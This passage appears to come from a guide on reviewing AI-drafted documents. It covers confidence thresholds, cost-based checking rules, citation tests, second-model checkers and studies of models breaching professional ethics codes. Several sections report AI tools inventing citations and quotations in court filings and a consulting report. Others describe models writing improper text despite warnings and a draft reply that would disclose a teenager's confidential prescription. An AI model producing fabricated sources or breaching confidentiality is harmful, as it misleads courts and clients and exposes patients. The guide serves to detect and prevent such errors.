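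Predictions from the July data were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy of all five arrangements. An organisation could therefore estimate V(x) once and use it to compare arrangements it has never tried. It would base the estimate on cases where people saw the AI's probability and someone later established the truth.

### What changes with a better AI

Agarwal and colleagues used the same V(x) to predict what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. They ran both models on 5,000 of the statements and gave Sol web search.

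| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of cases | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people | 45.5% | 13.9% |

With Sol, people would still decide about one case in seven, but the gain over using the AI alone would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4 (the paper calculates both from unrounded figures). The gain is small because most of Sol's remaining uncertain cases are close to the edge of the range where people do better. Having people decide every case would lower accuracy by more than three points.

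Even the 0.4 points is doubtful, because the prediction assumes that people would do as well on the cases Sol finds uncertain as they did on GPT-4o's uncertain cases. Sol has already searched the web for its cases, so they may also be harder for a person with a search engine. The researchers also examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Sol is therefore probably more accurate than 86.4%, and errors in the labels could easily hide a difference of 0.4 points in either direction.

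These percentages don't transfer to professional work. The participants were members of the public, and without advice they were right only slightly more often than someone who answered "true" every time (68.9% against 65.4%). A doctor with the drug chart open should do much better when checking a dose. The statements were also short, with a single true-or-false answer, whereas a letter contains dozens of claims and can omit something important. The rule also gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, but approving a doubled dose is usually far worse than querying a correct one.

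The method itself does transfer. If x is the chance that a drafted letter is right, V(x) is the chance that it is right after the doctor's check. For a doctor who catches 60% of wrong letters and spoils 1% of correct ones, the rule then gives the same break-even point as the earlier calculation. The doctor should leave a letter alone if it has more than about a 98.4% chance of being right.

### Giving reviewers evidence instead of a verdict

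People may benefit more from seeing an AI's evidence than from seeing a probability. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker searched the web and rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the share of runs that agreed with the majority rating as its confidence.

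The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of about five people working without it. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. Using the majority vote for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain was small because the 10.8-point improvement applied to only 15% of the sentences.

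Jain and colleagues then gave people different parts of the AI's work on the uncertain sentences. Showing the AI's verdict with either its reasoning or a confidence score helped people when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong. Showing only search results and quotations from web pages helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. With this evidence, the combined accuracy reached 91.3%. A probability alone gives a reviewer nothing to check, which probably explains why it helped so little in Agarwal's experiment.

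In a later round, when the participants had more practice, they were more accurate without help and the evidence no longer improved their results. Showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 threshold using the same sentences they tested it on, which makes the results look slightly better than they would on new material.

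### How much checking a good confidence score saves

Two AI systems can be equally accurate but need different amounts of review, because one is better at signalling which of its answers are wrong. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 systems on 750 clinical audit cases. Each system searched a patient's record to answer a question, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and stated its confidence as a percentage.

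The researchers, most of them at the AI company Scale AI, wanted at least 76% of the final answers to be right. For each system, they used half the cases to choose a confidence threshold and the other half to test it. A clinician would review any answer with confidence below the threshold, and the researchers assumed that clinicians would get 90% of the reviewed cases right.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
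|---|---|---|
| Right without any review | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Share of cases needing review | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| Estimated accuracy after review | 82.8% | 85.6% |
| Lowest reviewer accuracy that would still meet the target | 81% | 68% |

Accuracy after review is well above 76% because the test requires statistical confidence that the true figure meets the target. GPT-5.4 needs a third more review than Sonnet 5, although the two are almost equally accurate on their own. Sonnet 5 gives a randomly chosen right answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 68% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure is 60% for GPT-5.4 and would be 50% for a score that carried no information. Across the 16 systems, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones had almost no correlation with accuracy, so a buyer has to test for it separately.

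An accuracy target of 76% still allows almost one wrong answer in four, but reaching 85% required people to review more than 90% of cases with every system. No system could exceed 90% because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be wrong 10% of the time. Experiments on people approving fluent drafts suggest that reviewers may be wrong more often than that.

Confidence scores save more work when the AI is already accurate and the task is narrow. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tested six kinds of financial document work, such as extracting fees from fund documents, and allowed at most 1% of the output to be wrong. When the tools gave no confidence scores, people had to check all the output. When the tools had to cite sources and state their confidence, people had to check about 49%. That kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 configurations on cases not used to set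 the confidence threshold. Having the AI also check its own work reduced the share to 44%, but only 16 of 20 configurations then stayed within the limit.

This was a small study by one researcher, and four of the six tasks used synthetic documents that were cleaner than real ones. The confidence scores were almost useless for summaries of real filings, where the measure that was 68% for Sonnet 5 was only 52%. The hospital should therefore be cautious about choosing letters by confidence until it has tested the scores on its own summaries.

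### Why calibration is not enough

This testing is still necessary when confidence is calibrated. Suppose the AI is 90% sure and the doctor is 80% sure. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that relying on whichever is more confident can perform badly, even when both are calibrated.

One theorem covers yes-or-no questions on which two or more parties, such as a person and an AI, give calibrated probabilities. A fixed rule combines the probabilities into one answer, for example by averaging them or following whoever is more confident. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, in some situations it is less accurate than the least accurate party alone.

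An invented set of 45 claims shows how this can happen.

| Number of claims | AI's probability that they are true | Person's probability that they are true | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 90% | 90% | All true |
| 4 | 90% | 20% | All false |
| 4 | 20% | 90% | All false |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | True |

An AI and a person judge the same 45 claims, and both are calibrated. Each gives 40 claims a 90% probability of being true, and 36 of those are true. Each gives the other five a 20% probability, and one of those is true. Each therefore gets 40 of the 45 right, or 89%. They disagree on eight claims, and following whoever is more confident gives the wrong answer on all eight, which leaves 36 right, or 80%. Averaging their probabilities gives the same result.

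A calibrated AI is right on 90% of all the claims to which it gives 90%, but its accuracy can be different on the claims where the person disagrees, and in this example it is always wrong on those. The only exception is 100% confidence, because a calibrated party that gives 100% is always right and everyone else can safely defer to it. Real systems can rarely be trusted this way. In Chatrath's comparison, the Gemini models gave 100% confidence on up to 73% of cases but got only about 71% of all cases right.

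The theorem shows only that a rule can fail. Routing by confidence improved accuracy in both fact-checking experiments, where the researchers had measured how well people did on cases where the AI's confidence was low. Peng and colleagues conclude that a guarantee generally requires this kind of joint information, or predictions that are independent of each other. The hospital can get the joint information by having doctors review a sample of letters at every confidence level and comparing their corrections with a reliable answer key.

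### Errors the AI is confident about

Reviewers who check only the outputs below a confidence threshold cannot catch errors in outputs that the AI rates as safe. In Jain's experiment, the sentences below the threshold made up 15% of the total and contained about 47% of the AI's errors. The threshold concentrated errors well, but more than half were in sentences that nobody would have checked, so even perfect reviewers could not have removed them.

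Models that report the same confidence can differ in accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave an average confidence of about 98% on a set of chart-reading questions, but Sol got 97% of them right and Gemini 84%. The study also asked models questions about a folder of financial documents. The accuracy of Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 89% to 78% when the folder included irrelevant files as well as those with the answer. A firm that sets its confidence threshold for human review by testing only on relevant files may therefore let through more errors in ordinary work than it did in testing.

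On some tasks, some models are more confident when they are wrong. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on judging writers' ages. For five of them, confidence was either unrelated to accuracy or higher for wrong answers. That task is narrow, and *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) reports a more typical result. A model's most confident labels were not accurate enough to accept unchecked, but on most tasks its confidence still helped to rank labels by reliability.

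How an organisation obtains the score also matters. Agarwal and colleagues calculated GPT-4o's probability from the likelihoods it assigned to the words "true" and "false", and its answers were right 73.3% of the time. When they asked it to state a probability instead, accuracy fell to 67.5%. Reasoning models such as Sol don't readily provide the underlying likelihoods, and their stated probabilities are often round numbers. Scores that take only a few values leave few places to set a threshold. In Chatrath's comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different scores, and the only threshold that met the target sent every case to a clinician.

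### Combining confidence with stakes

A single confidence threshold for all outputs ignores the fact that some errors cost much more than others. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule that takes account of both. If q is the chance that an item is right, r is its residual error rate after a check, and L and c are the costs of an error and a check as before, checking is worthwhile when

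q < 1 − r − c/L

The more harm an error could do, the more confident the AI has to be before a person can skip the check. That harm depends on how people will use the output. A wrong date in a search index may be a nuisance, while the same mistake in a legal deadline could make a client lose a case.

The residual error rate also depends on q, because a letter that was probably right before the check is probably right afterwards. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that the doctors' catch rate is 60%, their false correction rate is 1% and each check costs $40. If an error in a high-stakes letter costs $20,000, they should check it unless it has at least a 98% chance of being right. If an error in a routine letter costs $1,250, the threshold for skipping the check falls to 93%.

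Suppose the tool drafts 1,000 letters, of which 200 are high-stakes and 50 are wrong. It has low confidence in a quarter of the letters, and these contain 60% of the errors. These figures are invented, but errors were similarly concentrated in Jain's experiment. If confidence and stakes are unrelated, the letters fall into four groups.

| Group | Letters | Wrong letters | Gain from checking each letter | Decision |
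|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, low confidence | 50 | 6 | $1,224 | Check |
| High stakes, high confidence | 150 | 4 | $85 | Check |
| Routine, low confidence | 200 | 24 | $39 | Check |
| Routine, high confidence | 600 | 16 | −$32 | Send unchecked |

The gains come from the same formula as before. If the doctors have time to check only 200 letters, they should work down the table and choose the high-stakes ones. The next table compares the ways of choosing letters.

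| Letters checked | Number checked | Wrong letters sent out | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50 | $0 |
| Random sample | 400 | 41.8 | $25,000 |
| High stakes only | 200 | 45.9 | $74,000 |
| Low confidence only | 250 | 34.2 | $69,000 |
| High stakes or low confidence | 400 | 33.3 | $81,800 |
| All | 1,000 | 29.5 | $62,500 |

Checking everything leaves the fewest letters with errors, but the last 600 checks cost $24,000 and prevent only $4,700 of losses. Checking only high-stakes letters leaves more errors than checking a random sample twice the size, yet gains almost three times as much. A hospital that chose its review method by the number of errors left would choose the wrong one in both cases.

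Combining the two criteria also means that 8.5% of the letters the doctors see are wrong, compared with 5% of all letters. People miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, so the higher rate may help the doctors stay alert. But the letters that the AI is unsure about may be harder for doctors too. In Jain's experiment, people were right about 71% of the uncertain sentences, compared with 81% of all sentences.

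The result depends heavily on the confidence scores predicting errors. If they did not, each group would have an error rate of 5%, and checking a routine letter would lose about $14 whatever the AI's confidence. The hospital should then ignore confidence and check only the high-stakes letters.

### Auditing the letters nobody checks

Under the combined method, 600 letters go out unread, and about 16 of them are wrong. If the tool gets worse at routine letters, the doctors won't notice, because they record errors only in the 400 letters they read. The hospital also needs to check a random sample of the unread letters.

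*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) used language models to decide which web pages people should review first, then re-examined 300 pages that had received low priority. In the re-examination, a model flagged 42 of them (14%) as serious candidates for review. Because a model did the flagging and the sample deliberately included more risky pages than usual, 14% is not an estimate of how many low-priority pages contain errors. The model flagged 15 of the 60 pages with medical context but none of the 30 general pages with few warning signs. An audit that samples each type of document separately is more likely to find a problem confined to one type.

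The audit should be large enough to show whether the hospital can keep leaving its routine letters unchecked. Checking them becomes worthwhile once about 6.9% are wrong. If auditors examine 200 of the unread letters and find five errors, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 1% to 6%, so the hospital can continue to leave them unchecked. Five errors in 100 letters would not be enough to support that decision, because the interval would extend to about 11%, which is above the threshold.

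Auditors need to compare each letter with the patient's record more carefully than a doctor would in an ordinary review. If they also caught only 60% of the wrong letters, an actual error rate of 2.7% would look like 1.6%, and a rate of 10%, well above the point where checking is worthwhile, would look like 6%.

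## Checking the facts in a draft

Reviewers catch far more errors when they compare a draft with its source than when they only read it through, so they need a routine that makes them compare the two. The following routine works for a court brief, a discharge letter or a consultant's report.

1. Split the draft into claims, each small enough to be either right or wrong.
2. Rank the claims by the harm each would do if it were false.
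3. Open the original source for each claim, starting at the top of the ranking.
4. Recompute the numbers.
5. Compare quotations with the source word for word.
6. Read the source material for anything important that the draft left out.

### What each step involves

Splitting a sentence into separate claims matters because a sentence can be partly true. A doctor who sees that the drug named in a sentence matches the chart may accept the whole sentence without noticing that the start date is wrong.

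Claims without a footnote also need checking. In a New Mexico criminal appeal, a lawyer filed a brief he had prepared with ChatGPT and not verified. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the brief contained testimony from four witnesses who did not exist, attributed false testimony to three other people, and misrepresented two of the court's own decisions. Looking up every case in the brief would have exposed only the misrepresented decisions, and to find the invented witnesses he would have had to check the trial record.

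The ranking depends on how people will use each claim. In a discharge letter, the current dose of a blood thinner comes before the date of admission, because the family doctor will rely on the dose when prescribing. Claims about a named person or company also belong near the top, since a false one can harm them and they are likely to notice it. A reviewer who checks in this order and runs out of time leaves the least dangerous claims unchecked. Within each level of harm, grouping claims that share a source, such as all the doses on one drug chart, saves time.

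The original source is the document that first recorded the fact, such as the drug chart for a dose or the judgment for a court ruling. Last month's letter about the dose or someone's summary of the judgment is a poor substitute. An AI summary is particularly poor, because it may contain the same mistake as the draft.

The reviewer should recompute totals, percentages, dates and units. They should also check what each percentage is a percentage of, and that percentages are not confused with percentage points.

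The quickest way to check a quotation is to search the source for its exact words. The Delaware Court of Chancery (2025) looked for the sentence "A party cannot unilaterally decide to stay discovery", which a motion had attributed to a decision called *Deutsch*, and could not find it in *Deutsch* or any other case. If the words are there, the reviewer should still read the sentences around them, since judgments often set out a losing argument before rejecting it.

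The last step, checking for omissions, is the easiest to skip because nothing in the draft shows what is missing. It works best if the reviewer listed the expected contents before reading the draft. The reviewer can then search the source for anything the draft left out that would change the reader's mind, such as an exception to a rule, a drug that the ward stopped, or a limitation in a study's methods.

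### Four tests for a citation

A citation needs four separate checks: whether the work exists, whether it is the work the citation names, whether it says what the draft claims, and whether it is still valid.

A reviewer can check whether a cited work exists by searching a database, and should not ask the model that wrote the draft. If the work exists, the reviewer then compares its author, title, year and page or case number with those in the citation, because AI drafts sometimes attach a real author to an invented title, or a real case number to the wrong name.

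For the third, the reviewer has to find the passage that supports the claim. The Delaware motion that misquoted *Deutsch* also cited a decision, *Terramar*, in an argument about discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. *Terramar* is a real case, but it did not involve discovery or make the point for which it was cited.

The fourth test is whether a work still has authority. A higher court may have overruled the decision, a journal may have retracted the paper, or a hospital may have replaced the guideline. The work also has to apply to the matter at hand. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania (2026) reviewed one motion and found eight citations that did not support the point they were cited for, came from the wrong jurisdiction or included inaccurate quotations.

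The first two tests often take about a minute each. The third can take an hour if the judgment is long and the draft gives no page number, which is probably why so many people stop after the second.

### A worked example

Suppose the hospital's managers ask an AI tool to write a paragraph for the board, which is deciding whether doctors' checks make AI-drafted notes safe. The paragraph is invented, but it cites the real study of dictated notes described earlier.

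Human review can greatly reduce the share of machine-drafted clinical notes that contain serious errors. Zhou and colleagues (2018) examined 217 notes that doctors had dictated to speech recognition software at two US health organisations. Clinically significant errors appeared in 63.6% of the drafts, but in only 7.8% after a transcriptionist had edited them and the doctor had reviewed and signed them.

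The reviewer splits this into six claims, ranks them and opens the study.

| Claim | Harm if false | What the study shows | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' review makes AI-drafted notes safe | High | Nothing about notes drafted by generative AI | Unsupported |
| Generative AI drafted the notes | High | Doctors dictated them and speech recognition software transcribed them | False |
| 7.8% had a significant error after the doctor's review | High | 7.8%, but a transcriptionist had edited the notes first | Misleading |
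| Review cut the share by 92% | Medium | A fall from 63.6% to 7.8%, which is 88% | False |
| 63.6% of the drafts had a significant error | Medium | 63.6% | True |
| The study covered 217 notes at two US organisations | Low | The same | True |

The citation passes the first two tests because the study exists and the names and year are right. It fails the third because the study did not examine generative AI. It would probably fail the fourth as well, since the notes date from 2016 and are weak evidence about the tools a hospital would buy now.

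The fall is (63.6 − 7.8) ÷ 63.6, or 88%. The wrong figure, 92%, is the share of finished notes that had no significant error.

The omission is harder to see because the 7.8% is correct, so a reviewer who checked only that number would approve the paragraph. Someone who kept reading would learn that professional transcriptionists had removed most of the errors before the doctors reviewed the notes. A corrected paragraph might read as follows.

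Zhou and colleagues (2018) examined 217 notes that doctors had dictated and speech recognition software had transcribed. A transcriptionist's edits reduced the share of notes with a clinically significant error from 63.6% to 14.7%, and the doctor's review then reduced it by about half, to 7.8%. The study did not test generative AI.

The most important correction was deleting the opening sentence, because nothing in the study supports it. A reviewer who only replaced "generative AI" with "speech recognition software" and 92% with 88% would still have sent the board a false conclusion.

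### Correcting the wording but keeping the false claim

In January 2026, lawyers in Delaware representing the plaintiffs in a dispute over legal fees filed a brief that had been revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, their opponents pointed out fictitious citations, made-up quotations and false statements of law in the brief. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted failing to verify the citations before filing, blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected brief.

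In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.* (2026), the judge, Vice Chancellor Lori Will, describes how the lawyer corrected the brief by removing the quotation marks around the erroneous statements but keeping the statements. For example, the corrected brief still cited a case called *Perconti* as showing that Delaware courts recognise that the financial interests of fiduciaries (people with a duty to act for others, such as company directors) almost always align with those of the organisations they serve. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

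Deleting the quotation marks turned a false quotation into a false paraphrase. This addressed the word-for-word check but left the third citation test undone. The lawyer then wrote to the court that the authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Someone could easily have confirmed in a database that the cases were real, but checking that they supported the arguments required reading them. Will ordered the lawyer to state whether he had personally reviewed the judgments when he made the correction.

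*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. He had given the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the original brief without rechecking their work. Knowing about AI errors in general evidently did not lead him to open the cited cases.

Lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE), a US campaign group, were suing Nevada brothels when the defendant's opposition brief pointed out that some of their citations did not exist or did not support their argument. The lawyers eventually filed an amended motion, but Judge Andrew Gordon found two serious errors still in it, according to his order, which Techdirt's *NCOSE Lawyers Got Caught Citing Fake Cases* (2026) quotes at length. One case, *Cross*, did not exist, and another, *Marcum*, was real but did not address the point.

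The full headline of Techdirt's article overstates the problem by saying that the corrected brief had "more fake cases". The order identifies one fake case and one real case that the lawyers misused, and treats both as errors they had failed to correct.

The motion cited both cases to argue that under Nevada law a contract made under threat is void (it never had legal force) and not merely voidable (the victim can cancel it). One of the lawyers told the judge that the argument still held without the two cases, but the team's new local lawyer admitted that he could find no Nevada law to support it. The bad citations had hidden that an important part of the motion had no legal basis.

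When a citation fails, the reviewer should treat the claim as unsupported until someone finds a source that supports it. If nobody can, the claim has to go, along with any conclusion that depends on it. The reviewer should then check the new version, because a replacement citation can also be wrong.

The opposition brief listed the errors, but one of the NCOSE lawyers told the judge that the group's lawyers had not read it, although they had been asked to review the reply. If someone outside the team has already found mistakes, reading their objections is the easiest check available.

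### Relying on a check that nobody made

In August 2026, lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that their filings in a Los Angeles case cited decisions invented by AI (LAist, *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, 2026). Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* reports that the filings also contained fabricated quotations.

The lawyer responsible said she had used Irys, a platform built for legal work. According to Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, she believed it was connected to her firm's subscription to Westlaw, a major legal database, and checked citations internally. In her own review, she later found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings, as well as wrong case names and quotations that did not appear in the real decisions.

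This explanation is the lawyer's own, and Brinsa writes commentary on AI failures, so it is less certain than the admission. But the mistake is easy to imagine, since someone who believes that software has already opened the sources will reasonably spend the time on something else. Before skipping a step, the reviewer needs to know exactly which check the tool performed on this draft.

In June 2026 the consulting firm KPMG withdrew a report on companies' use of AI agents (The Irish Times, *KPMG the latest firm to be caught out using AI*, 2026). UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others had said that the report's claims about them were untrue (Constantin, *KPMG pulled its AI report*, 2026). The fastest way to check those claims would have been to ask the organisations themselves.

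GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, examined the report's 45 references. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported the results in *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026).

| What GPTZero found | References |
|---|---|
| Pointed accurately to a real source | 5 |
| Used a real organisation or article but changed the title and added invented details | 28 |
| Too vague for anyone to verify | 12 |

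Most of these references would pass the first citation test if a reviewer applied it carelessly, because a search for the organisation or article brings up something real, but they fail the second. GPTZero attributes the errors to AI and has a commercial interest in that explanation, but the reviewer's job would have been the same if a human analyst had made them.

The report's claims about named companies were also wrong. It described Sara, an Emirates assistant, as a chatbot that could change passengers' bookings by itself. InternetUA reports that Sara dates from 2023 and cannot make bookings. A reviewer who ranked claims by harm would have put this one near the top, and an email to the airline might have settled it.

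### What citation checkers can find

Software can do some of this work. A citation checker extracts the references from a draft and looks them up in a database. Brinsa describes the current documentation for Irys, which lists a separate function for this. It checks whether a case exists, whether the citation is accurate and whether the decision is still good law. (It is unclear which features the State Farm lawyer had.)

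Those checks correspond to the first, second and fourth citation tests. They leave out the third, whether the case supports the sentence, which was the problem in Delaware.

| Citation | What was wrong | Would a database check find it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Cross* | The case does not exist | Yes |
| *Deutsch* | The quoted words are not in it | Only if the tool compares quotations |
| *Marcum* | It does not address the point | No |
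| *Perconti* | It is about something else | No |

A citation checker is still well worth using. It can test every reference in a long brief within minutes, and a nonexistent case is embarrassing and easy to find. But when every reference passes, the reviewer may stop checking. Tools that repair references carry the same risk. If software had replaced the altered titles in KPMG's report with the real ones, the list would have looked better, but nobody would have known whether the articles supported the text.

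A firm can find out which kinds of error its tool catches by giving it a short test document that contains an invented case, a misquoted case, a real case cited for something it does not support, and an overruled decision. A person still has to check for the kinds it misses.

Software that detects AI-written text doesn't show whether a passage is accurate, since both people and AI can write accurate or false passages. Its results also depend heavily on the settings. Brinsa describes a Stanford study in which moving one detector's threshold raised the share of legal complaints flagged as AI-written from about 10% to about 98%.

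### Checking each claim with a model

More advanced tools use a language model for the third test. They split the draft into claims, search for a relevant passage for each one, and have the model judge whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. Human reviewers follow a similar procedure, but a model can read a long judgment far faster than a lawyer can.

A fact-checking tool's result depends on which passage its search finds. InternetUA reports that false claims from KPMG's report had already entered the indexes that ChatGPT and Gemini use. A tool that searched the web for Emirates' chatbot could therefore find KPMG's version, or an article based on it, and mark the claim as supported. Where possible, the tool should search a collection of original sources, such as the patient's record or a database of judgments. If it must use the web, the reviewer should count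 several pages that repeat one report as a single source.

Splitting a draft into claims can also remove the context that makes them misleading. In the worked example, the tool would pass the statement that 7.8% of notes had an error after the doctor's review, because the study contains that figure. No claim in the draft mentions the transcriptionist, so the tool would not flag the omission. To find such gaps, the reviewer could give the model the study and the draft and ask which facts in the study would make a reader doubt the draft's conclusion.

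### Using a second model as the reviewer

A simpler approach is to ask another model to review the whole draft. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review*, Alharbi (2026) measured how many errors this finds by planting 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it contradicted the results. Others reversed a conclusion or a trend, or made the text disagree with a figure. Alharbi checked that each error could be detected from the paper itself.

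Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, then reviewed the papers. They found 12.1% of the errors when given an ordinary request for a review, and 22.2% when given a one-sentence instruction to verify specific comparisons, such as the numbers in the abstract against the tables. This fits the programming experiment described earlier, in which people missed defects mostly because their checks were too general.

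The instruction is worth adding because it takes no extra work and nearly doubles the number of errors found, but the models would still have missed 78 of every 100 errors.

The models' overall verdicts were even less useful. Human reviewers gave the clearly weak papers an average score of 3.4 out of 10 and the clearly strong ones 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models gave every group between 7.0 and 7.2. Half of these reviews also described figures the models had not been given. A reviewer should therefore ask a model for specific errors and their locations, and ignore its general opinion of the draft.

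Both models are old, and current ones would probably find many more of these errors, so 22% is a poor estimate for a tool bought today. Alharbi also removed the reference lists, so the experiment did not test citations. The task was easier than most professional fact-checking in one respect, because each contradiction was inside the paper and the models did not have to find another source.

The results for different kinds of error are more useful than the averages. The table shows what each model found when given only the text and the ordinary request.

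| Planted error | Pixtral-Large | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid statistical claim | 67% | 28% |
| Number that contradicts the results | 36% | 1% |
| Reversed trend | 0% | 0% |

Using both models would have helped little with the contradictory numbers, since Qwen found almost none. For reversed trends it would not have helped at all. (Pixtral's lead may be partly artificial, because the same model had proposed the errors and later judged whether the reviews had found them. A person who rechecked 63 of those judgments agreed with 92% of them.)

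### Why a checker should not share the drafter's mistakes

A second model is useful to the extent that it is right where the first was wrong. If a model has learned a false date for a court decision, it will often repeat that date when asked to check it from memory.

In an invented example, a tool drafts 1,000 claims, 50 of them wrong, and two checkers each judge 90% of the claims correctly. The first checker's mistakes are independent of the drafter's, so it misses 10% of the wrong claims, or 5. The second makes the same mistake as the drafter on 30 of the wrong claims and misses 10% of the other 20, so it misses 32.

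| | Independent checker | Checker that shares mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims missed | 5 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Correct claims flagged | 95 of 950 | 68 of 950 |
| Claims judged correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Catch rate | 90% | 36% |
| Wrong claims among those it passes | 0.6% | 3.5% |

A pass from the second checker lowers the chance that a claim is wrong only from 5% to 3.5%. Yet the two checkers have the same accuracy, so a supplier could advertise the same figure for both. The second would also seem more convenient, because it flags 86 claims for a person to look up instead of 140.

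Running one model many times and taking a vote removes random errors, but not mistakes the model makes consistently. When Jain and colleagues did this with an AI fact-checker, more than half of its errors were on sentences where over 62% of the runs agreed on the wrong rating.

Using another company's model as the checker should help, although models learn from much of the same public text and can pick up the same misconceptions. Giving the checker different information is likely to help more. If the drafting tool received only the first half of a patient's record, a checker given the same half cannot discover what is missing, so it should get the complete record directly from the hospital's system. A calculator or a database lookup is better still where one applies, because it doesn't depend on what a language model has learned.

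The organisation should test a checker on errors its own drafting tool has made, collected from earlier reviews. Errors invented for the test may be ones the tool would never make and the checker easily catches, which would inflate the catch rate.

The checker should also give the passage behind each verdict and its location in the source. A reviewer can then read the passage in context instead of trusting the verdict or searching the whole document. The reviewer should do this for the highest-ranked claims even when the checker has passed them.

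## Checking a draft against professional norms

Suppose the hospital also uses AI to draft replies on its patient portal, the website where patients read their records and write to their doctors. A mother uses her 15-year-old daughter's account to ask whether a new acne antibiotic is safe with the girl's other medicines. The draft replies that it won't interfere with her contraceptive pill, which the girl had asked for in confidence. A fact check would pass this reply because it is true and the pill is in the record, but sending it would reveal the prescription to her mother.

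US federal privacy law and state laws let adolescents consent to certain kinds of care and give them privacy rights over the related records, as Liang, Vedak and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using a Large Language Model to Identify Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access*. Sending the reply could therefore break the law even though it is accurate.

### Why a true draft can break a rule

Sometimes nobody has given the AI tool the relevant rule. Many rules are local, and some exist only as staff habits, such as a clinic's practice of passing all repeat prescriptions to its pharmacist. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated checkers tested on drafts at Stanford were notably weak at detecting breaches of such routines.

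A rule can also depend on facts the tool doesn't have, such as who wrote the message. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework to Assess the Quality* (Lee, Richards and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at an Ohio medical center that limited the tool's access to records, partly to protect privacy. For general messages, the tool received the patient's age, allergies and future appointments, but no clinical notes.

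A request may itself conflict with a professional norm. If a mother asks for a full list of her daughter's medicines, the most obviously helpful answer is to provide it, but that would breach confidentiality.

Other rules require judgment. An instruction to show empathy doesn't specify how much to say about a patient's fear, and wording that comforts one person may irritate another.

The hospital can add missing rules to the tool's instructions and give the tool access to more of the record. The hospital still needs people to refuse improper requests and make the judgments.

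### How often models break professional rules

Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed measurements in *TenetBench*. They used a model to write requests that each conflict with a particular clause in one of 15 Russian-language codes of ethics, for professions such as doctors, auditors and notaries. They paired each request with a legitimate one based on the same situation and gave 279 pairs to 14 combinations of model and reasoning setting. A judging model then compared each answer with the clause.

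The models breached the clause in 67% of their answers to the conflicting requests, mostly without refusing or giving a warning. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5, breached it in 15% of cases. The breach rate depended heavily on the duty.

| Duty | Answers in breach, all 14 | Answers in breach, best three |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 39% | 10% |
| Avoiding misleading communication | 63% | 21% |
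| Professional competence | 70% | 23% |
| Conflicts of interest | 75% | 35% |
| Following set procedures | 77% | 33% |

Anichkov and colleagues suggest that models do better on confidentiality because general safety training covers privacy. Few people outside a profession would recognise a breach of its procedures. Such a breach often looks like ordinary editing, as when a client statement gives a total where the code requires separate items. The 11 weaker configurations breached 86% of the clauses that require an action and 71% of those that forbid one.

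These rates are a poor guide to everyday work, because the researchers designed the requests to cause a conflict. The legitimate requests are a better guide. Depending on the model, between 10% and 21% of the answers to them breached the clause. But 50 of the 279 legitimate requests accounted for 91% of these breaches, so some of those requests probably invited a breach too. Most of the models were also well behind the best available.

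A draft that contains a warning can still be unacceptable. Of the 551 answers that warned the user without refusing, 400 also provided the improper text. Two of the three models tested did worse with step-by-step reasoning turned on, because they refused less often and more often wrote the improper text with a warning attached.

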